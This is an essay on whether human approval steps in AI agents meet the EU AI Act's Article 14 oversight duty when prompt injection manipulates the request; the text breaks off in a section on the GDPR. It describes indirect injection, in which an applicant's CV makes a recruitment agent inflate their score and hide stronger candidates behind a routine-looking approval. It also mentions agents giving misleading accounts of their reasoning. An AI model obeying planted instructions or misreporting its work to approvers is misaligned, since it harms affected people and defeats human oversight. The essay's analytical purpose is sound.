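# Does human approval of AI actions satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act when the requests can be manipulated?

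## Article 14 and how an injected action reaches the approver

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its most detailed requirements for AI systems apply to those in categories it lists as high-risk, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Article 14, on human oversight, requires anyone who builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can follow what it is doing, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard its output or stop it.

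An AI agent plans a series of steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software, by opening files, querying databases or sending emails. Many agents have an approval step, in which the system waits for a person to allow or refuse a proposed action. This is an obvious way for a company to try to comply with Article 14, since the action doesn't happen unless a person allows it. But the approval step is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The agent can then ask the approver to allow an action the outsider chose, in a request that looks routine.

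No court could yet have ruled on whether approving such a request counts as oversight under Article 14, because the duty does not apply until December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. For now, the best starting point is the wording of Article 14.

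### The wording, paragraph by paragraph

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page of its online guide to the Act, has five paragraphs. Two kinds of organisation carry the duties in and around it. The provider develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. So a software company that sells a recruitment agent is a provider, and an employer that runs the agent on its applicants is a deployer. (Someone who uses an AI system in a purely private capacity is not a deployer at all. The definitions are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.)

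Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including with "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can ensure they are "effectively overseen" while they are in use. The provider's duty therefore covers the screen on which somebody approves an action. The Act doesn't define "effectively", and much of the disagreement about approval steps is over that word. It can be read to mean that the person has a real power to refuse, or that the person uses that power to catch bad outputs reasonably often.

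Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to reduce the risks that a system poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, or prevent them altogether. This applies both when people use the system for its intended purpose and in cases of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose which may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A recruiter who lets a recruitment agent read applications is using it as the provider intended, so the risk from a prompt injection in an application arises in intended use, whether or not the applicant, who does not operate the system, has "misused" it.

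Article 14 seems to cover a hostile applicant's attack that gets past the security measures, because under paragraph 2 oversight is meant in particular for risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements". A provider might reply, and would be partly right, that a hostile applicant is a security problem that belongs under Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

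Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build measures into the system before sale, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. An approval step is a built-in measure, while a rule that a second recruiter rereads a sample of the rejected applications would be a measure for the deployer. In either case, the provider must identify the measure before the system reaches the market and, under Article 13, describe it in the instructions for use, so it cannot leave the customer to work out oversight alone.

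The phrase "level of autonomy" is hard to apply to approval steps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that complete many steps alone. An agent that pauses before each action looks less autonomous, so its provider could argue that it needs less oversight of other kinds. But an agent that reads two hundred documents, scores them and writes up the results before pausing has done nearly all of its work unsupervised, so the pause does not make it much less autonomous.

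Paragraph 4 is the longest. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". An agent that has started taking instructions from a job applicant is surely a dysfunction.
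- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely, or over-rely, on a machine's output automatically. The drafters single out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, and a ranked shortlist is exactly that.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools and methods are available.
- (d) Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. To override is to replace the output or set it aside.
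- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An approval step partly meets (d), because a person who refuses has disregarded the output. It doesn't cover reversing the output, which happens after the action has run. Whether the step helps with (a) and (c) depends on what the request contains, and a box with two buttons and no detail helps with neither.

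Paragraph 4 gives providers leeway in two ways. It requires that overseers be "enabled" to do these things, so the provider must make them possible but has not automatically failed if an overseer had the means and did not use them. It also qualifies all five abilities with "as appropriate and proportionate", which a provider can use to argue that less is required. That argument is weaker for recruitment than for most software, because legislators put recruitment on the high-risk list for its potential effects on people's rights.

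Paragraph 5 concerns remote biometric identification only, and includes a rule that two people must verify a match, which matters later as a comparison.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Otherwise, they may organise the work as they like.

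This year's amendments relaxed the Act's general duty on staff AI literacy, so that no particular result is required, but deployers of high-risk systems remain subject to the stricter competence duty in Article 26(2), according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Practice seems to lag behind that duty. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart can show who the approver is, but not whether they know what a prompt injection is or could refuse a batch of two hundred decisions at five o'clock without getting into trouble.

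### Which agents, and from when

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, credit and law enforcement. Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you’re hired, fired, promoted* quotes the employment entry, which includes systems used "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

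Article 14 clearly covers a recruitment agent. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories by what they do, and they mark the recruitment agent, which screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails, as high-risk. For the coding agent, they list transparency duties and product-security law but no high-risk entry. Ropes & Gray say that general office AI tools are generally not high-risk, even when staff use them in connection with hiring, though they warn that the distinction is not always clear. An ordinary email assistant is therefore usually outside Article 14, even if it has many approval steps and an attacker can easily manipulate them.

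Whether an assistant counts as high-risk depends partly on how its provider presents it, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines. If the provider offers it as suitable for almost any use and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service does not help if the marketing suggests otherwise. An employer may also take on a provider's duties if it takes a general assistant that was not high-risk and changes its intended purpose to screening job applicants.

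In the same draft, the European Commission says that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system whose intended purpose is on the list, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring somebody's sign-off. The exemptions are for things like narrow procedural tasks. On the Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even though the recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement algorithmic recommendations", because its scores are a primary input to the decision. Tools that only schedule interviews or only email applicants to acknowledge receipt are exempt.

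Nor can a provider split a recruitment agent into a high-risk ranking part and an exempt emailing part if the parts work together towards the selection of candidates. The Commission would assess the linked components, agents included, as a single system. (All of this is a non-binding draft, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. The recruitment examples don't look like close calls, though.)

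Article 14 was originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, moved that to 2 December 2027. For AI systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices or toys, the date is now 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to missing harmonised standards, the European technical standards that providers would follow to show that they comply. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the legislators chose fixed dates, which do not depend on those standards, and advises companies not to count on another extension. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same two dates.

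The Omnibus did not change the text of Article 14. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows no changes to it, and the Commission's consolidated version of 27 July 2026, which labels amended passages, marks none in that article.

A high-risk system already on the market before its compliance date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment agent sold to private employers in early 2027 could therefore, in principle, stay outside Article 14 for years. It is unclear how long that would last in practice, because a provider that keeps replacing the underlying language model may find it hard to argue that the design has not changed significantly.

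### How planted instructions get through

A language model receives both its user's request and the documents it is working on as text, and it cannot reliably tell which text carries authority. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) attributes prompt injection vulnerabilities to this inability to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. In a direct injection, the user tries to talk the model out of its rules. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in something the model reads for the user, such as an email, a webpage or an uploaded file. Only the indirect form matters here, because the user is honest and the attack comes from the document.

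Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says agents that browse the web are vulnerable to injected instructions because any page, embedded document or advertisement might carry them, and because an agent that follows them can do a lot, from filling in forms to downloading files. The attacker needs no special access. Liao and colleagues let their simulated attackers write only where ordinary users can, such as in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file. The attackers couldn't see the user's request, so they guessed what a user would probably want from that page and worded the planted text to fit. A job applicant hardly has to guess, because whatever reads the application is there to judge it.

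Indirect injections succeed much less often against the strongest models than they used to. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July results from a benchmark of these attacks run by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 0.2 per cent of single attempts and 2.0 per cent of the time within fifteen attempts. The fifteen-attempt rate was 16.5 per cent for Muse Spark, the best model from any other company, and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

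OpenAI's own tests of the same model produced a lower figure, with 3.77 per cent of indirect attacks on Sol succeeding on average as of August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI averaged over attack attempts in its own test environments, while Gray Swan's figure allows the attacker fifteen tries, so the two don't conflict. TechRepublic adds that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

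The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. This is a very good result, but if the scenarios are independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate of successful attacks is still about 2.3 per cent. The article also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

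Agents that operate a whole computer did far worse in the recent past. In tests by Liao and colleagues, injections succeeded 50 per cent of the time against an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 and 83 per cent against one built on Opus 4.5. Those models are older and the test was different, so the rates are not directly comparable with the summer ones. The summer rates are also becoming out of date, as OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a newer model, on 3 September. It seems safe to say that the rate against the best models is low but not zero, and that it varies about tenfold between leading companies' models. An employer that buys a recruitment agent may not know which model it uses.

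Low success rates also add up over many attempts. Suppose a hundred applicants plant instructions in their applications over a year, each gets one try, and the benchmark's 0.2 per cent rate applies to them. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. The real chance could be lower, because applicants are presumably less skilled than professional testers, or higher, because many employers will run something weaker than Opus 5.

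Liao and colleagues counted attempts separately from successes because agents often tried to carry out the harmful action but were too clumsy to complete it. The highest attempt rate was 92.5 per cent, while the highest success rate in the same part of the study was 66.2 per cent. If the agent has an approval step, the approver encounters the attack when the agent attempts the action. The attempt rate is therefore a better guide to how many bad requests a person will face, and how many of those lead to harm depends on what the person does next.

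### The recruiter's screen

For example, an employer might advertise for an accountant, receive 180 applications and process them with a recruitment agent bought from a software company. The agent scores each application against the job description, proposes eight people for interview and drafts rejections for the other 172. The software company has built in an approval step, so the agent doesn't send emails or change any applicant's status until a recruiter agrees. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The recruiter is the approver and the person the employer has assigned to oversee the agent under Article 26(2).

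One applicant has planted instructions in their application. Someone who opened the file would see an ordinary CV, about average among the applications. The agent reads the planted text and acts on it, scoring this applicant near the top and marking down two stronger candidates. It writes up the results in its usual style, then displays its request for approval.

| What the recruiter sees | What the recruiter does not see |
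|---|---|
| A request to approve a shortlist of eight and send 172 rejections, with buttons to allow or refuse | The planted text, which the agent read and the request leaves out |
| The applicant in third place, with a high score | That the score came from the applicant's own instructions and not from the job description |
| A line of explanation: relevant experience, meets all the criteria | That the agent wrote this line after the planted text had already changed its task |
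| The figure 172, with a link to the full list | Two people on that list who belonged among the eight |

The shortlist and the rejections are a single injected action, meaning an action that the system proposes or takes because of a prompt injection. The request to approve them is a manipulated request, meaning one that is for an injected action or whose description an attacker has shaped. This request meets both conditions, but a request for an injected action can also be accurate. If planted instructions led the agent to propose emailing the whole applicant database to a stranger, and the request described this accurately, most recruiters would presumably refuse. The shortlist is a harder case because the injected action is the same kind of action as the legitimate one the recruiter expected to approve that day.

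The recruiter could check the eight shortlisted CVs in perhaps half an hour, and might find the third-placed applicant's unremarkable and wonder about the score. To find the two people who should have been on the shortlist, the recruiter would have to read all 172 rejected CVs. At three minutes each, that would take more than eight hours, and the employer bought the agent to avoid that work.

The two rejected candidates bear the harm. Under Article 26(11), the employer has to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them, but they will not learn that another applicant interfered with it, because the employer does not know. If the employer finds out a month later, it can write to them again, but it may have filled the post by then.

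The recruiter's screen has working controls to refuse the batch, take a name off the shortlist, or stop the agent, but nothing in the request gives the recruiter a reason to use them.

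## The view that an approval step with power to refuse is enough

If the recruiter allows the manipulated shortlist, the software company can still argue that it has complied with Article 14. On this capability reading, the provider's duty is to give people certain powers. The recruiter had the power to refuse, and how the recruiter used it is a separate matter, perhaps one for the employer. This reading suits providers because they can satisfy it with features they control, but it also has considerable support in the text.

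### The case from the wording

The argument starts with the word "enabled" in Article 14(4). The Spanish version, which Spain's AI supervisory agency reproduces in its guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025), uses the verb *puedan* ("can"). All language versions of EU law have equal authority, so this is some evidence that the legislators meant to give overseers a power, not to guarantee a result. The European Commission's summary of the article, which has no legal force, also uses the phrase "must be able to".

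The individual abilities fit this reading too. A refuse button does not let the recruiter reverse anything, but because point (d) reads "disregard, override or reverse", a provider can argue that no undo button is needed. Point (b) is about remaining aware of automation bias, and a recruiter who is aware of it can still trust a machine too much. If the legislators had wanted to reduce the bias itself, they could have required providers to do so.

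Another argument for this view is that providers must show conformity before they sell a high-risk system, when they cannot yet observe a customer's recruiter using it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) explains that providers either check their own system, which is called internal control, or have an outside body assess it. Providers of recruitment systems use internal control. It would seem odd to fine a software company because one customer's recruiter was tired, especially as Article 26 makes the customer responsible for choosing and training that person.

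A provider can test the approval screen on users before sale and count how many bad requests they allow, which weakens the timing argument. Buscemi and colleagues also point out that the Act relies on monitoring after sale. The timing argument still supports the narrower claim that a provider is not responsible for every individual lapse, but few people would dispute that.

### Two people for a face match

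The best textual evidence that confirmation counts as oversight is in Article 14(5). It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The legislators chose human confirmation before the action as an extra safeguard for some of the most sensitive systems in the Act, which suggests that they considered it a real form of oversight.

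In *Recital 73* of the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the legislators call the two-person rule an "enhanced human oversight requirement". They add that it should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be enough for the system to record the separate verifications in its logs. If two logged confirmations can satisfy the enhanced requirement, one ought to satisfy the ordinary one. The legislators also exempted police, migration, border and asylum authorities from needing a second person where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

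But the same paragraph can support the opposite conclusion. The legislators required two people because a wrong match can have serious consequences, which suggests that they did not trust one person's confirmation where the stakes are highest. A defender of the capability reading can answer that they deliberately limited the two-person rule to biometrics. That answer seems right on that point, and it would be hard to read a second approver into Article 14 for recruitment.

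Paragraph 5 gives this view only limited support, because it requires two people to verify the match as well as confirm it. With a face match, each of them can compare the two pictures and form an opinion. A recruiter who allows 172 rejections based on the agent's summary has confirmed them without verifying any, and a second recruiter who read the same summary would add little. Paragraph 5 also applies "in addition" to the rest of the article, so even two proper verifications do not replace the five abilities in paragraph 4.

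### Who argues this way, and how far

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, come close to defending the view. They propose software that sits outside an agent, checks each action before it runs and can pause the agent to ask a person. They call such a pause "a direct implementation" of Article 14. (Kaptein and Khan list an affiliation with Kyvvu, a company that is developing software of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in being right.)

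Their framework shows what approval amounts to once it becomes a line of code. Before each action, every rule gives a number π between 0 and 1, the probability that the action would break that rule. The software combines these into v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. For a high-risk agent, one rule gives 1 if the agent is about to do something external, such as sending an email, and its earlier steps include no human approval. That makes v equal to 1, whatever the other rules give. Once a person clicks to approve, this rule gives 0 and drops out of the calculation, whether the person read 180 applications or none. (As written, the rule does not even require the approval to be for that particular action, though a real product presumably would.)

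Kaptein and colleagues do not think an approval step with power to refuse is enough. They write that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose", and they warn that an organisation's agents can produce more requests than people can meaningfully review. They add that somebody could manipulate an agent into reaching the approval step through a series of actions that each look harmless. They endorse software that pauses selectively and shows the reviewer the relevant steps that led to the request. The recruiter's screen, with its summary and link, falls short of that. Their defence against prompt injection is a mandatory check before the agent does anything with personal data, and they discuss it under Article 15, not Article 14.

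Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, states the capability reading more clearly, writing that Article 14 requires that a human "be able to override", not that one be present. Bauer finds this worrying because neither a regulator nor a customer can see that ability in the system's output. They can see that somebody had the job and attended the training, which Bauer calls "a poor proxy" for that ability. As evidence, Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament tears from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

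Bauer models what could make a promise of human backup believable. A firm sells work worth v that AI helped to produce, and pledges to pay an amount L if the work fails and the client can prove it. If clients can prove a share θ of the failures, L must be at least v/θ for them to recover their loss on average, so a firm whose clients can prove half the failures must pledge at least twice the value of the work. But courts will enforce a pledge only up to some multiple m of the loss, and the firm can pay only what it has. The pledge works only if θ is at least 1/M, where M is the smaller of these two limits, both expressed as multiples of v. If courts enforce nothing beyond compensation, m is 1 and clients would have to be able to prove every failure.

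Courts might enforce a larger multiple if they considered keeping a human backup an interest worth protecting. But in the model, they recognise that interest only in a market where such pledges already work. This circularity is the fixed point in the paper's title. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest.

The model is about firms that sell expert work, but its logic also applies to manipulated requests. The employer in the recruitment example does not know that anything went wrong, so θ is close to zero, and no pledge a court would plausibly enforce could make up for that. Anyone who adopts the capability reading has to accept that outsiders may rarely be able to check whether the capability exists.

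AESIA supports approval steps more straightforwardly. Its non-binding guide says that having a person validate each action before it takes effect is usually the recommended arrangement for high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. AESIA is less keen on letting the system act and reviewing the results afterwards, since harm to people's rights can be hard to undo. In its example of a system that proposes welfare payments, an official can go through the families' applications one by one. AESIA's support is therefore for case-by-case approval, which a recruiter does not do when allowing 172 rejections with a single click.

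### The reading as a form to fill in

Until courts rule on Article 14, assessors will mostly judge compliance by checklist, which suits the capability reading. The question of whether a person can refuse is much easier to answer than whether they would. Two assessors will also usually agree on the first question, which is an advantage when a breach can bring a substantial fine.

Buscemi and colleagues turned the Act's high-risk requirements into 66 verification activities. Each is either a control, which checks safeguards, procedures or documents, or a test, which is an experiment on how the system behaves. All seven activities for human oversight are controls. One is to "confirm that a human operator can take control" of the system at any time, and another is to make sure there are tamper-evident logs. For robustness and security, five of the seven activities are tests, including adversarial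 testing. A provider that followed the list would test whether an attacker can fool the agent, but not whether the agent's request would then fool the approver.

They also filled in the list for a system that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles, in a project with the Swedish manufacturer Scania. The entry for manual override is that engineers and operators can override the system's decisions "during development". That is a yes, although Article 14(1) is about the period when the system is in use. (The project was still at the testing stage, and Buscemi and colleagues want others to extend their list.)

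The checklist manual that AESIA (2025) published with its guides works in a similar way. A company gives each recommended measure one of eight ratings, mostly according to whether it has documented the measure and put it in place. If it has done both, the spreadsheet automatically shows "adaptation complete". The company also has to enter how difficult the measure seems, but the form has no place for how well it worked. For example, AESIA's oversight guide recommends a mode that tests users with deliberate errors. A company could build and document that mode and receive the top mark without reporting how its users did.

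### The recruitment agent on this reading

The recruitment agent would do well on such a form. Suppose that the software company's instructions mention prompt injection, that the screen carries a notice about trusting scores too much, and that the system logs every approval. On the capability reading, the five abilities in Article 14(4) come out like this:

| Ability | What the recruiter has | Enough? |
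|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system and detect anomalies | Instructions that mention prompt injection, and a link to the full list | Doubtful, since the planted text appears neither in the request nor in the CV as the recruiter would see it |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A notice on the screen | Yes |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Scores and a line of explanation | Doubtful, since the agent wrote that line after the planted text had changed its task |
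| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Buttons to refuse the batch or take a name off the shortlist | Yes, until the rejections go out |
| (e) Stop the system | A control that stops the agent | Yes |

The two doubtful rows are a problem even for the capability reading, because they concern what the recruiter is able to do. Under Recital 73, systems should also include mechanisms that "guide and inform" overseers, so that they can make informed decisions about whether to intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a broader version of this complaint. It treats the list in paragraph 4 as design requirements and objects that they naively assume that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

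A defender can reply that the recruiter could have noticed that an unremarkable CV had a high score. The abilities also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and injections rarely succeed against the best models. These points are fair for a provider that uses one of those models, but less convincing for one that doesn't. A defender who makes them also concedes that a refuse button is not enough by itself. The most defensible version of the view is probably that the provider must supply both the power to refuse and enough information to use it, and that an assessor can judge both from the design.

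### What "effectively" adds

Critics of the capability reading start from paragraph 1, which requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". If any power to refuse were enough, that word would add nothing, and courts are generally reluctant to adopt a reading that makes a word in a law redundant.

A defender would answer that the full phrase, "can be effectively overseen", is also about what is possible. Paragraph 4 opens with "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", so a provider that gives overseers the five abilities has arguably done what paragraph 1 requires. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which discusses a draft of the Act, gives this some support by treating the abilities as indicators that the oversight measures are effective.

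An indicator can be wrong, however. If a system can mislead its overseers without leaving any sign, they cannot oversee it effectively in that respect, whatever controls they have. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the list as "enabling measures" but holds that, if reactive oversight is not effective enough, the effectiveness requirement would still oblige providers to design for more. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) reject the idea that providers are not responsible for whether overseers are actually aware of automation bias, because Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard.

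*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes the most radical objection. It defines an overseer as someone who can intervene without being a necessary link in every decision. Requiring a person to click "approve" therefore does not make them an overseer, and if they rubber-stamp the output, there is no meaningful oversight. A person who monitors the system and steps in when needed may protect people better than one who must approve every decision, which is close to the opposite of AESIA's advice. On this definition, the recruiter, whose click the agent needs before it can send any email, would be part of the process that someone else should oversee.

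## The view that approving a manipulated request is not effective oversight

The opposing view, the effectiveness reading, starts from two of the five abilities in Article 14(4) that were doubtful even on the capability reading: detecting anomalies, in point (a), and interpreting the output correctly, in point (c). It holds that an oversight measure satisfies Article 14 only if a competent person using it has a realistic chance of catching the risks it is meant to address. A recruiter who has a working refuse button but cannot tell a manipulated shortlist from an unmanipulated one doesn't have that chance. Under this reading, the recruiter doesn't have to succeed every time, and the software company is not at fault if the recruiter wasn't looking.

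### What the approver cannot see

Point (a) is about monitoring the system's operation, but an approval request shows only the end of it. The recruitment agent went wrong earlier, when it followed instructions in one of the 180 applications it was reading. When the request appears, the recruiter can detect this only from signs in the result, such as a high score for an unremarkable CV.

Point (c) requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available", so a provider could argue that the recruiter only has to do as well as the tools allow. But the tool on the recruiter's screen is a line of explanation from the compromised agent, so it fails when the recruiter needs it.

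Giving the recruiter more of the agent's own material would not easily fix the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list what an overseer would have to follow, including the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks and its exchanges with other components. They describe this material as dense, fast and spread across components that can change or disappear. They also point out that agents can give misleading accounts of themselves, for example by writing out reasoning that does not reflect what drove the action. In their view, a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop". Unlike a longer explanation from the agent, the original applications, including any text that an ordinary viewer hides, would be independent of it.

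### Over-reliance and deception

Point (b), on automation bias, doesn't solve this problem, because relying too much on a system that hasn't been manipulated is a different failure from believing a request that an attacker has shaped. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that researchers often understand it as a lack or misplacement of attention.

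Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided participants through a simulated fire emergency. Every participant followed it towards a blocked exit, although it had already malfunctioned and a safe route was clearly marked. The participants could see the information they needed, so a warning not to trust the robot might have helped some of them.

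A recruiter who approves a manipulated request may be paying full attention. Bayes' rule shows why attention isn't enough. For anyone who reads a request,

odds of manipulation after reading = odds before reading × P(this request | manipulated) / P(this request | honest).

If the attacker gets the agent to produce the kind of request an honest agent would produce, reading it doesn't help the recruiter tell whether the batch was manipulated. If one batch in 500 is manipulated, the chance that this one was is still one in 500 after the recruiter reads the request. A warning about prompt injection might make the recruiter warier, but they would be equally wary of honest and manipulated batches and would refuse more of both. To refuse manipulated batches more often than honest ones, they need a clue that is more common in the manipulated ones, and when the request looks normal, that clue has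 to come from outside the request.

In practice, the fraction is probably rarely exactly 1, because attackers are clumsy and agents sometimes phrase things oddly. Over-reliance and deception can also happen together. A recruiter who doesn't open any of the eight shortlisted CVs is over-relying on the agent as well as being deceived. A reminder about automation bias might prompt them to open the CVs, but they would still not find the two candidates wrongly placed among the 172 rejections. Awareness of the bias helps only to the extent that the recruiter can realistically get independent information.

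The distinction also affects who should fix the problem. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for making the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias when the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. That criticism is much weaker for manipulated requests, because the agent's tendency to follow planted instructions and the approval screen that omits them are both parts of the system the provider sold. A provider can cite its on-screen notice about trusting scores as evidence for point (b), but not for (a) or (c).

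### Whether Article 14 covers an attack

The effectiveness reading applies to manipulated requests only if Article 14(2) covers the attack behind them. Article 14(2) seems to cover it, because the employer is using the agent for its intended purpose when the agent reads the planted text. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticizes the Act for defining foreseeable misuse in terms of an intended purpose without explaining whether the provider, the deployer or a third party determines that purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* page seems to answer this, since it defines the intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider".

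Foreseeable misuse would fit less well, because the applicant only sends the agent a document. The definition includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, which might cover an applicant whose own AI tool wrote the planted text, but that reading seems strained.

The difference matters under the Act's risk management rules, given on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. Providers must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but their duty to adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures refers to known and reasonably foreseeable risks that arise when a system is used for its intended purpose. A provider would find it hard to call prompt injection unforeseeable when companies publish benchmark results on it.

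The provider's reply that attacks belong under Article 15 has some merit, but the provider seems to have duties under both Article 14 and Article 15. Article 15(5), on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance", and a shortlist that an applicant has changed is clearly an altered output. But oversight under Article 14 is also meant for risks that remain despite the other requirements.

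### Overseers set up to fail

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act naively expects overseers to follow agents in real time and to halt or reverse their actions. According to the paper, an emergency stop works only if someone can say in advance what should trigger it, which is difficult for an agent that meets new situations, and undoing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to. The employer can't unsend the emails, for example, even if it apologises to the 172 people.

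*Regulating AI Agents* also argues that the software company may not know enough to help. Most providers of agents build on another company's model, and the Act doesn't require model makers to disclose enough detail for this kind of oversight. The provider can't count on its customers to fill the gap either. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, but the paper doubts that this general duty extends to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. If that's right, telling customers to reread a sample of the rejections is a weak substitute for a better approval screen.

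This critique leaves open how a court should read Article 14. If nobody can make an agent's behaviour clear to an overseer in real time, a court might conclude that agents with approval steps fail the requirement, or equally that "as appropriate and proportionate" cannot require the impossible. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that policymakers should change course, so it mainly criticises the Act itself.

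Mitchell and colleagues think the problem gets worse over time, because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who keep approving requests stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue, and people who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill they need to spot mistakes. This is a version of the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators become less prepared to step in as machines become able to do more. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a provider that tests its approval screen only on recruiters who are new to it will probably overstate how well the screen works a year later.

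They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, agents could learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. A manipulated request from such an agent would presumably be just as confident and easy to skim.

The position paper collects other people's research. Some of its evidence is self-reported, and several of the studies are on programmers or essay writers, so it isn't clear how strong the effect would be among recruiters. The paper does give a reasonable answer to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, which is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action.

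Melanie Fink, an associate professor of European law at Leiden, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a new commentary on the Act. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), Fink organises the requirements around three markers of effective oversight: the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system and the environment they work in. The capability reading relies almost entirely on authority, which the recruiter has. The recruiter's comprehension is poor because the request leaves out the one fact that matters. The environment is poor too, because a single button covers 180 people and the employer bought the agent to save time.

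Fink writes that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions they lack the time or understanding to influence, which Fink calls setting the human up for failure. In Fink's view, people are not great at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, though they can do other useful things, such as giving the affected person a hearing. Neither double-checking nor a hearing would have exposed the manipulated shortlist. The two rejected candidates didn't know about the attack, so they had no reason to ask for a hearing about it.

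### Token involvement under data protection law

EU law has dealt with nominal human involvement before. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, and an employer might try to avoid the rule by having somebody click "approve".

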